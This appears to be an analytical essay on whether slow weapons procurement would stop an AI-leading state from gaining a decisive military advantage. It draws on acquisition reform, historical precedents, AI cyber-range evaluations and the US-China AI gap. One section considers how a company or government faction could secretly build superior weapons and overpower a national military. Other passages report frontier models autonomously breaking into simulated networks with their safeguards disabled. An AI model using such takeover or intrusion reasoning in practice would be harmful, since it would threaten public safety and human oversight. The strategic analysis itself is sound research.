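Under the new system, a "portfolio acquisition executive" runs a group of related programmes and has more authority to move money between them and change what a weapon must do. Officials should also prefer equipment that arrives sooner, even if it doesn't meet every requirement, as the Navy did when it accepted a shorter range for Polaris. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* reports that the service had five of the new executives in place early on, in fields such as fighters, weapons and propulsion.

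Schwartz (2026) points out in *Department of War Acquisition Reform* that these ideas are not new. Earlier reformers had already tried keeping programme managers in their jobs longer and managing weapons in portfolios, and buying commercial products was already policy. This history suggests that officials find it easier to write such rules than to follow them, though the reform could still succeed.

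In the Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy, Hegseth ordered seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. He wanted troops to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

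Two of the projects directly concern the development cycle. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation and feed the results back into both development and operations. According to Stanley, it uses data from live exercises, which its builders can check their simulations against. Open Arsenal has the more ambitious aim of "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". That might be realistic for reprogramming a jammer after a spy satellite picks up a new radar signal, but not for a new missile, which has to be physically built. In May 2026 Stanley described the project mainly as a way to share data between military and intelligence organisations, and he gave no example of a weapon that had resulted from it.

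He reported elsewhere that his office had cut the time to award some flexible contracts, which are exempt from many of the normal rules, "from years to as little as 45 days". If "years" meant two years, that would save about 22 months, or a sixth of GAO's average programme length. But 45 days is the best case, and his office buys mostly software and data services. A missile maker would still need to obtain rocket motors, however quickly it won the contract.

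Most of the other results so far are agreements. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Accelerates Low-Cost Strike Weapons Push Through New Commercial Partnerships*, reports that the Pentagon aims to buy more than 10,000 cheap cruise missiles over three years from 2027. It also hopes to buy more than 12,000 Blackbeard hypersonic missiles over five years, if they pass their tests and Congress funds them. Deliveries on this scale would be a huge change. But Replicator's target also looked achievable when Hicks announced it, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives reasons to expect that such targets are too high. People generally underestimate how long projects take, the American armed forces value a "can-do" attitude, and programme managers who promise more tend to get more money.

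It is too early to know how much time the reforms will save. Contract negotiations can get shorter within a year, but it takes longer than that to find out whether a programme that used to take 11 years now takes six.

### Delivery is not adoption

An army that receives 10,000 drones needs pilots, repair crews, spare batteries and enough radio frequencies before it can use them all. It also needs doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with them, so that an artillery commander knows when to ask for a drone and a helicopter crew knows where the drones are flying. Somebody has to decide which units will own the drones and which will lose soldiers to make room.

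Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the military assimilates it. He compared the problem to being offered a feast when "your jaw is wired shut". In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the Pentagon's rigid divisions lead it to neglect fields such as AI and cyber.

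The Pentagon's experience with Project Maven suggests that the military can take years to adopt AI even when there is no new missile or aircraft to build. Maven began in 2017 with software that looked for threats in drone video. The software worked, but analysts still had to move between eight screens that did not share data. According to Stanley, the breakthrough came when engineers sat with the analysts and rebuilt the system around how they made decisions. By May 2026 Maven had more than 50,000 users, and Stanley credited it and a related data system with helping American forces strike over 13,000 targets in a few weeks of war with Iran. He calls this the result of a seven-year effort.

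The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, spread much faster, reaching over 1.2 million users by the same date. But only a little over 30,000 people had received training through it, about one for every 40 users. The number of users also doesn't measure whether anyone plans or fights better.

Old equipment causes further delay. Many of the US Army's weapons cannot exchange data, and connecting each pair usually takes custom engineering, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Investor.bg. In 2026, after seeing the open software that Ukrainian forces use, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll brought manufacturers together to connect more than 50 systems. AI could probably write most of the connecting code if the companies gave it access.

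In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, someone would still have to turn it into factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The military would then have to make thousands more decisions before it could use the swarm. The people involved want different things, and each knows something the others don't. Fearon compares the limits this puts on collective choice to the limits set by physics, citing Arrow's theorem, a proof that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

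The comparison with Arrow's theorem is too strong for an army, because the theorem assumes that no single person dictates the result, and a general can give an order. Fearon's point about scattered information is harder to answer, because the general may order every brigade to adopt the swarm without knowing that one has no trained mechanics and another has no safe place to fly. AI could collect much of this information by asking thousands of soldiers at once, but officers who expected to lose their units might not answer honestly.

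### How armies adopted electricity

Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), look at how long militaries took to adopt electricity, which they consider the closest precedent for AI. Both are general-purpose technologies, which have uses almost everywhere but bring benefits only after many other things change. The first practical generators date from the 1860s, but electricity took many decades to spread across the armed forces.

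| Use of electricity | Introduced | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British fleet | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in the German air force |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet |

Some of the delay came from people protecting their positions. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship. Skilled workers were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

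Money and enthusiasm weren't enough in Russia. The military paid for research, trained scientists and supported local firms, and it had some successes, such as electric mines. But the civilian electrical industry was too weak to supply equipment and skilled people for everything else. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian orders sent by radio, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

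Russia kept up with Britain much better in submarines than in electricity. Ding and Dafoe use this to argue that general backwardness did not cause Russia's failure with electricity. A navy can run good submarines with a small group of experts, but electrifying an entire military takes a whole industry.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this only as a rough guide based on a single case, and they mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner. Unlike electricity, capable AI could also shorten the delay a great deal by teaching soldiers to use it and rewriting the software it has to work with.

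A state seeking a decisive advantage may not need to transform its whole military. Equipping a specialised unit with one new weapon is more like adopting the submarine than adopting electricity. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. That took 13 years in peacetime, but it suggests that the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how fast a leading state could adopt a single powerful weapon.

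But slow adoption doesn't necessarily help states that are behind. In Ding and Dafoe's account, the military backed by the strongest civilian industry gains most, even when adoption takes decades.

### Whether a small group could overtake a slow army

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, warns that slow procurement could also let a private company or a faction within the government defeat the US military by ignoring the normal procurement process. If AI made technology advance 30 times faster than in the recent past, an army that takes three years to buy anything would field equipment the equivalent of 90 years out of date. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military. Davidson suggests that a group with weapons 30 to 100 years more advanced might defeat it with a hundredth of that, or $10 billion.

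Slow procurement would then be a reason to expect a sudden shift in power instead of a gradual one. Pruet and colleagues describe a milder version of the same mismatch. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, then before the last of America's 12 new missile submarines first deployed, the science would have moved far beyond anything their planners expected.

Davidson's sum counts only the army's delay, but the group would need time to build and test its weapons too. If technology advances s times faster than before, the gap between them, in years of progress at the old rate, is

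gap = s × (army's delay − group's delay)

| Speed of progress (illustration) | Army takes 3 years longer | Army takes 1 year longer | Both take equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 90 years | 30 years | none |
| 10 times | 30 years | 10 years | none |
| 3 times | 9 years | 3 years | none |

A group that avoided three years of paperwork but spent two extra years hiding its factories would be in the middle column. A 30-fold speedup in weapons technology is also uncertain, and it is unlikely for anyone if physical tests hold back progress. That speedup is most likely in software, where a group could test thousands of versions a day without a test range.

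The $10 billion is a guess based on the size of the technological gap. At $1,000 each, that sum would buy ten million drones, more than twice what Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. But it would buy little heavy industry if the group needed its own. Lockheed Martin is spending almost as much to modernise its munitions plants. *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* (Harper, 2026) reports plans to invest billions of dollars in a single facility in Maryland that would help build submarines. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

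Even very advanced weapons run out of ammunition. A squadron of modern fighters could beat any air force of the 1930s in a single battle, but it would run out of missiles long before it had destroyed all of a large enemy's aircraft. To defeat a whole military, the group would need either enormous numbers of weapons or a way to disable its command system at the start.

Secrecy is probably the hardest part. The group would have to buy explosives, motors and electronics in bulk, and find somewhere to test-fly its weapons. A government that noticed in time could stop it without better technology, by having police arrest the organisers and cut off the factory's electricity while most of the weapons were still unassembled. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its workers with the help of wartime censorship, control of large areas of land and the full support of the president, but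 Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

A company could make drones openly for export and keep their full abilities secret, which would be easier than hiding a factory. A faction inside a government would have an even better chance, because it could use official test ranges and classify the work as an approved programme. Davidson suggests watching for secret weapons projects, automating procurement so that the regular military keeps up, or slowing technological progress until procurement is both fast and safe. Automated procurement would narrow the gap in the table, but if it also removed most of the officials who now have to approve a weapon, fewer people could notice a faction buying weapons for itself.

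## Advantages that need little new hardware

A state that leads in AI might gain a decisive advantage without new weapons, contrary to Premise 1 of the bottleneck argument. It could break into enemy computers, put better software on the weapons it already owns, or get more out of its existing sensors and staff. It can copy a program onto ten thousand computers in an afternoon, whereas new missiles have to wait for factories, test ranges and procurement offices. If any of these methods were enough to win, delays in producing weapons would do little to protect its rivals.

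### Cyber attack

In his Senate testimony, Mitre imagined an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. His example of a sudden "wonder weapon" is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. The enemy would still have its army and its missiles, and Mitre claims only that such a strike could upset the military balance "in key theaters".

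The best public evidence on how close AI is to this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get through an attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. On average it completed 22 steps, while the next best model completed 16.

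AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
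| April | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

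The run counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, who notes that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. (The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours may be for the fastest run.)

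Cyber attacks avoid most of the delays that slow the development of new missiles. For the price of one Dark Eagle missile, $67 million, a state could buy about 400,000 model runs at $168 each, and it could do many of them at once. It would still need computers to run the models and a practice network, which takes time to build.

An AI lead could also matter a great deal in cyber operations. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. If the trend continued, a state with a two-year lead would have models that could handle tasks 8 times as long as its rival's on the slower estimate and about 34 times as long on the faster one. AISI warns that the trend is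 not a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, and they succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set.

### Why a simulated network is easier

By the formula used earlier for missiles, twelve successes in twelve runs would show a reliability of about 83 per cent against this one network. They would be weak evidence of how often a model would succeed against other networks.

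Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-defended network. Its computers had automatic protection, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, though a government with its own models could do the same.

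Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies on their own. But he says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. AISI expects that better tools, more computing power or a human guide would improve the models' results.

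The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again without planting any weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30 per cent of the medium ones, up from 15 per cent. This is rapid progress against real products, but a strike meant to leave an enemy unable to respond would have to work against nearly every important system at once.

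Some of those systems are not connected to any outside network. In the Perry World House essay, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way across such an "air gap". Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached isolated computers at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, but probably only because someone carried it inside. A cleverer program would not necessarily make it quicker to recruit someone to do that.

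Stuxnet also shows how an attacker loses access after discovery. It destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. When researchers found it, software companies fixed the flaws it had used, and Iran installed new centrifuges. An attacker with far better AI might find new flaws faster than defenders could fix the old ones, but defenders can also use AI to find flaws. In a two-week exercise, AISI had various models search a copy of its research platform. They found several flaws, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

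A rival's defenders may not be far behind either. In tests described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models anyone can download performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state that kept its best models secret could have a longer lead, but only until it used them and the victim began to study the attack.

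### What a cyber attack does for other forces

Disrupting an enemy's computers achieves little unless other forces exploit the confusion. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems used in Ukraine and other European countries. Ukraine's forces found other ways to communicate, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv. Weisiger points out that Russia has had every reason to use its full range of cyber weapons since then, but has not disabled Ukrainian society.

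The American attack on Iran in February 2026 made better use of the opening. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said cyber and space units moved first and disrupted Iran's sensors and communications. He claimed this left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to The Record. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*.

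Caine was describing his own side's success, and outsiders can't easily check it. An editor's note to Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, describes the cyber side of the war as one of the hardest to observe. Iran also kept enough forces to fire back, since the war used up about two thirds of America's stock of Patriot interceptors by the estimate mentioned earlier. Analysts don't yet agree on how long the effects of cyber operations last. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* raises the question of whether these operations are most useful for enabling a first strike or can also sustain the physical damage afterwards. Former officials and operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected the cyber units to focus more on gathering intelligence and to save some capabilities for particular moments.

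A leader using this route would not have to invent new weapons, but it would need aircraft, missiles and trained crews in position before the attack. The United States already had them. A state with excellent AI and a weak military would have to build those forces first, with the usual delays.

### New software for existing weapons

Suppose an air force has 1,000 fighters and its factory can build 80 a year. Replacing the fleet would take more than 12 years. If the improvement is software that a ground crew can install on one aircraft in a day, 50 crews could update the whole fleet in 20 days. The pilots would already know how to fly the aircraft, and the bases would already have the fuel and spare parts.

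The Patriot air defence system shows how much software can affect a weapon's performance. In the 1991 Gulf War, it had a small software timing error that grew the longer the system ran. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and the error made it look for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. According to the GAO's 1992 investigation, Israel had reported the problem on 11 February and the Army released corrected software on 16 February, but the new version didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Engineers needed no more than five days to fix the program, and delivering it took another ten. A modern network could shorten those ten days to minutes if the weapon was connected to it.

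Ukraine's small attack drones are a more recent example. A pilot steers the drone using video from its camera, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone hits. Ukrainian firms now fit some drones with a small computer that recognises the target and guides the drone for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

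If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average.

| Chance of a hit | Drones needed per hit | Hits from 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 1,500 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 7,500 |

On these figures, better guidance has the same effect as a fivefold increase in drone production. The success rates come from people working on the drones rather than from a controlled trial, and they may be higher than an average unit would achieve. Somebody also has to buy and fit the guidance computer, though it is far easier to make than a missile seeker.

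Older equipment can slow this route a good deal. A missile with no camera cannot recognise a tank, however good its software is. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35 fighters because the software for their upgraded onboard computer was not ready. Better AI might have finished that software sooner. But F-35s built with the older computer would still need the new one to run it, so the air force would again have to wait for parts and workshop space.

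Updates also need testing, although judging by the X-62A, this could take months instead of years. A fault in an update can spread as quickly as an improvement. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. If an air force updated all its fighters in 20 days, a faulty update could ground the whole fleet in that time, so a careful air force would update a few squadrons first and wait to see whether they had problems before updating the rest.

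The enemy would also adapt. Weisiger describes how both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. A drone that guides itself can ignore much of the jamming, but it can still get caught in a net. A leader in AI could send out improved software every week, and its lead should help it stay ahead of the enemy's countermeasures. However, overcoming some of them would require new warheads or airframes, which would have to be made in a factory.

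### Intelligence and planning

Armed forces collect far more pictures, recordings and intercepted messages than their analysts can examine. Better AI could search all of them without new satellites. It could also help a commander choose which targets to attack and which aircraft to send.

Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, could match the output of a targeting centre that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison comes mainly from exercises and measures how many targets a staff can process, not whether the army would win more battles.

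In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, planning software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while human planners took 16 minutes to produce three, according to a general involved. Some of the software's plans were not workable. The Air Force later reported that, in the same series of experiments, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people. These results come from exercises rather than combat.

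American forces used the systems in the war with Iran, but AI's contribution is hard to measure. The 1,000 targets of the first day, and the 13,000 that Stanley mentioned for the first few weeks, also depended on aircraft, missiles and years of earlier intelligence. Neither figure shows how many targets American forces would have hit without AI.

Faster planning also runs into physical limits. Suppose an air force finds 200 targets a day and has the aircraft and bombs to strike 300. If AI doubles the number it finds to 400, the air force will still strike only 300, which is 50% more than before. It will also use up its bombs 50% faster. Better intelligence could therefore cause a state with small stocks to reach the limits of its factories sooner.

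A state could also gain intelligence from old intercepted messages without new sensors. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. In December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A state that secretly made a larger such discovery might be able to read years of a rival's intercepted military messages within days.

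Nothing so dramatic has happened in public. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a possible attack on a newer type of encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes it as a method for quantum computers, which are not yet powerful enough to carry it out, so this attack would depend on new hardware. A rival that suspected a leak could also change its codes and move its forces, although the leader would still have the information it had already read.

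Weisiger gives a more general reason to doubt that superior planning would win wars. In a contest between capable opponents, each side learns to be unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, and the attacker can't see the result, even a perfect planner will choose the unguarded road only half the time. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan worked, but French and British generals could have cut off the advance if they had understood it sooner. An AI might have identified the same plan as Germany's best option, but the plan could still have failed.

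This argument is weaker when AI improves what a commander can see as well as how he reasons. If the attacker's drones can watch both roads, the coin toss no longer protects the defender, who then has to hide troops or send decoys. The contest then depends on sensors and deception, where the side that leads in AI may have an advantage.

### Large gains and decisive ones

Each of these gains might be too small to decide a war, but their combined effect could be much larger. Suppose new software doubles the chance that each weapon hits, better intelligence raises the number of useful targets by half, and better planning gets 30 per cent more weapons into the fight. If the gains multiply, the leader's forces become 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9 times as effective.

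The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in 1916 that shows what this might be worth. In his "square law", a side's fighting strength is

strength = q × N²

where N is the number of its units and q is how effective each one is. With q at 3.9 times the rival's, the leader could destroy a force of equal size and lose only about 14 per cent of its own. That would be a decisive victory, won without a new aircraft or missile. But because numbers count twice in the formula, a rival with about twice as many units would be an even match.

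The model assumes every unit can find and shoot at the enemy, but modern armies spread out and hide. The three gains might not multiply, since finding more targets doesn't much help a force that has run out of missiles. Weisiger thinks advanced militaries destroy each other's equipment so quickly that even the side with AGI would need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. The illustration is therefore more plausible for a short war than a long one.

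Timing could make up for some of these weaknesses. A leader might keep its best cyber access secret until its aircraft were in the air, and then need it for only six hours. It could use those hours to destroy air defences or seize an island, and the rival could not reverse that by repairing its networks later. The Iran campaign shows that a strong military can combine its forces in this way. A nuclear-armed rival might accept such a loss, because recovering the island would not be worth a nuclear war.

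The rival would be much less likely to accept defeat at home, where it could still threaten nuclear retaliation. To remove that threat with software alone, the leader would have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's submarines and launchers using its existing sensors and weapons. It would have no new interceptors to stop any warheads that survived.

Premise 1 is therefore weak when the rival has no nuclear weapons or its survival is not at stake. A leader that already has a powerful military could gain a great deal in months. The premise is much stronger when the leader seeks a decisive advantage over a large nuclear power, because it would probably still need new sensors and interceptors.

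Weisiger adds that winning a battle does not guarantee the political result a state wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. He doubts that AI could write propaganda that makes people act against their basic interests, and expects that people who suspected such manipulation would resist more fiercely. His examples involve occupying and rebuilding a country, which is among the hardest things a victor can attempt. A state that wanted only a port, a trade concession or the end of a rival's weapons programme would need much less cooperation from the people it had defeated.

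## Whether the lead outlasts the delay

Premise 6 of the bottleneck argument is that the fielding delay is long enough to matter. Whether it is depends on the rival's delay as well as the leader's.

Let L be the AI lead, Dl the leader's fielding delay and Dr the rival's. If the leader has a workable idea for a weapon today, it will field the weapon in Dl years. The rival has the same idea L years later and fields its version in L + Dr years. The leader's window of advantage, the time for which it alone has the weapon, is

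W = L + Dr − Dl

If W is negative, the rival fields the weapon first.

| Case (illustration, in years) | AI lead | Rival's delay | Leader's delay | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both build equally fast | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The rival builds faster | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| AI shortens only the leader's delay | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

If both sides take equally long to build and test new weapons, a six-month lead in AI becomes a six-month lead in weapons, whether the delay is four years or forty. But if their delays differ by about a year, that difference matters more than the AI lead.

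The two-year window in the last row is probably too long. If the leader's AI can cut a year and a half from its delay, the rival should have equally good AI six months later and could make the same cut, which would shrink the window back to half a year. To keep the two-year window, the leader would need something its rival can't quickly copy, such as a large stock of robots, or an AI lead that grew while it was building.

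### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Most recent estimates put Chinese AI between four and nine months behind American AI. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched an American model four months older.

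Reports disagree on whether China still trails America in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a website-coding test. But a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a conversation published by CFR, a US foreign policy institute. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by September the model had fallen from third to ninth place in one general ranking.

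Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also called the gap "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March (figures from Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). But models with very different abilities can get similar scores if the test is too easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on school mathematics problems and the American model Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On a much harder test, which requires working attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57.

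The gap may now be growing. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that it could reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure only for cyber tasks.

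A seven-month lead is about 5 per cent of the 11 years that major American programmes take on average to field a weapon, according to GAO. If both countries took about that long, China could cancel out the American lead by finishing in ten years and five months.

These estimates may not describe the gap at the time that matters. They mostly compare models that companies have released, so a secret government project could be further ahead. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the first country to reach that point might also pull away from the other.

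### Which country could build faster

China did nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing by value in 2023, and the United States about 17 per cent. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, and American factories about 34,000. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute, says China can generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity 15 times faster.

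These figures make it plausible that China would build faster than the United States in an emergency, but none of them measures how fast either country can field a new missile. Much of China's output is consumer goods, and American firms lead in some of the hardest products, such as advanced chip designs. Still, if a weapon needed a new factory, Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that China would build the factory at least a year faster, which alone would outweigh a seven-month lead in AI.

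The comparison also helps estimate how large a lead the United States would want. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The formula gives a rough answer for weapons. If China could field weapons a year faster than the United States, a two-year window would require a three-year lead in AI, much longer than any gap in Epoch's data.

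Qian warns that people exaggerate the Chinese threat by counting advantages that do little for frontier AI. This is a fair criticism of claims that China is about to have the best models, but factories and power stations matter for weapons because they affect how long it takes to build a force from a new design.

### What a short window could be worth

At the normal pace of technical progress, a window of half a year would usually be too short to matter. At 30 times that pace, the speed Davidson assumes, it equals 15 years of progress. A state with a half-year window would need progress at 40 times the normal pace to get 20 years ahead, the low end of Aschenbrenner's figure for the Gulf War coalition's lead.

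Faster progress also makes building slowly a bigger disadvantage. If the rival fields its weapons half a year sooner, as in the second case in the table, then at 30 times the normal pace the rival has the 15-year advantage. But if physical tests hold progress to three times the normal pace, half a year gives it an advantage of only 18 months.

Very fast progress would also create a difficult choice for the leader. A weapon that took four years to field would be 120 years behind the leader's latest designs when it arrived. The leader could keep changing the design, but would then have to repeat tests and refit the factory. If it kept the old design, the rival might start later with a better one and field it only slightly later.

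### What the rival can do during the delay

The formula assumes that the rival has to design the weapon on its own. If the rival steals the design a month after the leader finishes it, L is one month for that weapon, however far behind the rival's AI is. A longer delay gives spies more time, and more people handle the design once factories and suppliers need it.

The first Soviet atomic bomb shows that a country can steal a weapon's design and still need years to build it. Spies passed on details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists closely copied it, which saved them design work and dead ends. But they had to build a reactor and make the plutonium, so they did not test their bomb until August 1949, four years after the first American test.

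The rival can also copy the AI itself. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. Dotterrer argues that ideas about AI spread in months or even weeks anyway, because researchers publish them and companies release models that anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

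Dotterrer concludes that the country that fields AI fastest will win, not the one that makes the most discoveries. But his evidence is about AI methods, and a government would guard the design of a submarine sensor far more closely than a company guards a research paper. He also notes that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built nuclear weapons, because the materials are hard to get. If a new weapon also needed scarce materials, a rival could not build it just by knowing how it worked.

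A window also matters little if the leader can make only a few weapons before it closes. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but it had about nine bombs in 1946 and around 50 in 1948. Suppose a leader starts producing a new missile half a year before its rival and makes 500 a year, while the rival makes 1,500. Nine months after the leader starts, each side has 375 missiles, and from then on the rival has more. If the missile would be decisive only in thousands, the leader never has a decisive advantage, even though it fielded the weapon first.

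Finally, the rival may be able to counter a new weapon without building the same one. Suppose the leader takes four years to field an underwater sensor network, and the rival could build convincing decoys in one. If the rival notices the project after two years, its decoys can be ready a year before the network is, but if it learns of the network only when it goes into service, it is exposed for a year while it builds them. The leader's advantage here depends more on secrecy than on the rival's industry or AI.

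### Whether a small lead in an industrial explosion compounds

An industrial explosion might make even a short lead permanent if the leader's factories grew fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Whether they would depends partly on the shape of the growth curve.

If two economies start at the same size and both double every year, a half-year head start keeps the leader about 1.4 times as large as its rival. If growth accelerates, as Forethought expects, that ratio rises. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

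| Time since the leader's start (illustration) | Leader's size | Rival's size, starting half a year later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 years | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.75 years | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.88 years | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

This pattern can't last, because it would make the economy infinitely large after two years. Once growth stopped accelerating, the rival could begin to close the gap. A short lead therefore matters most if the leader can do something irreversible while the ratio is high, such as disarming its rival or cutting it off from raw materials.

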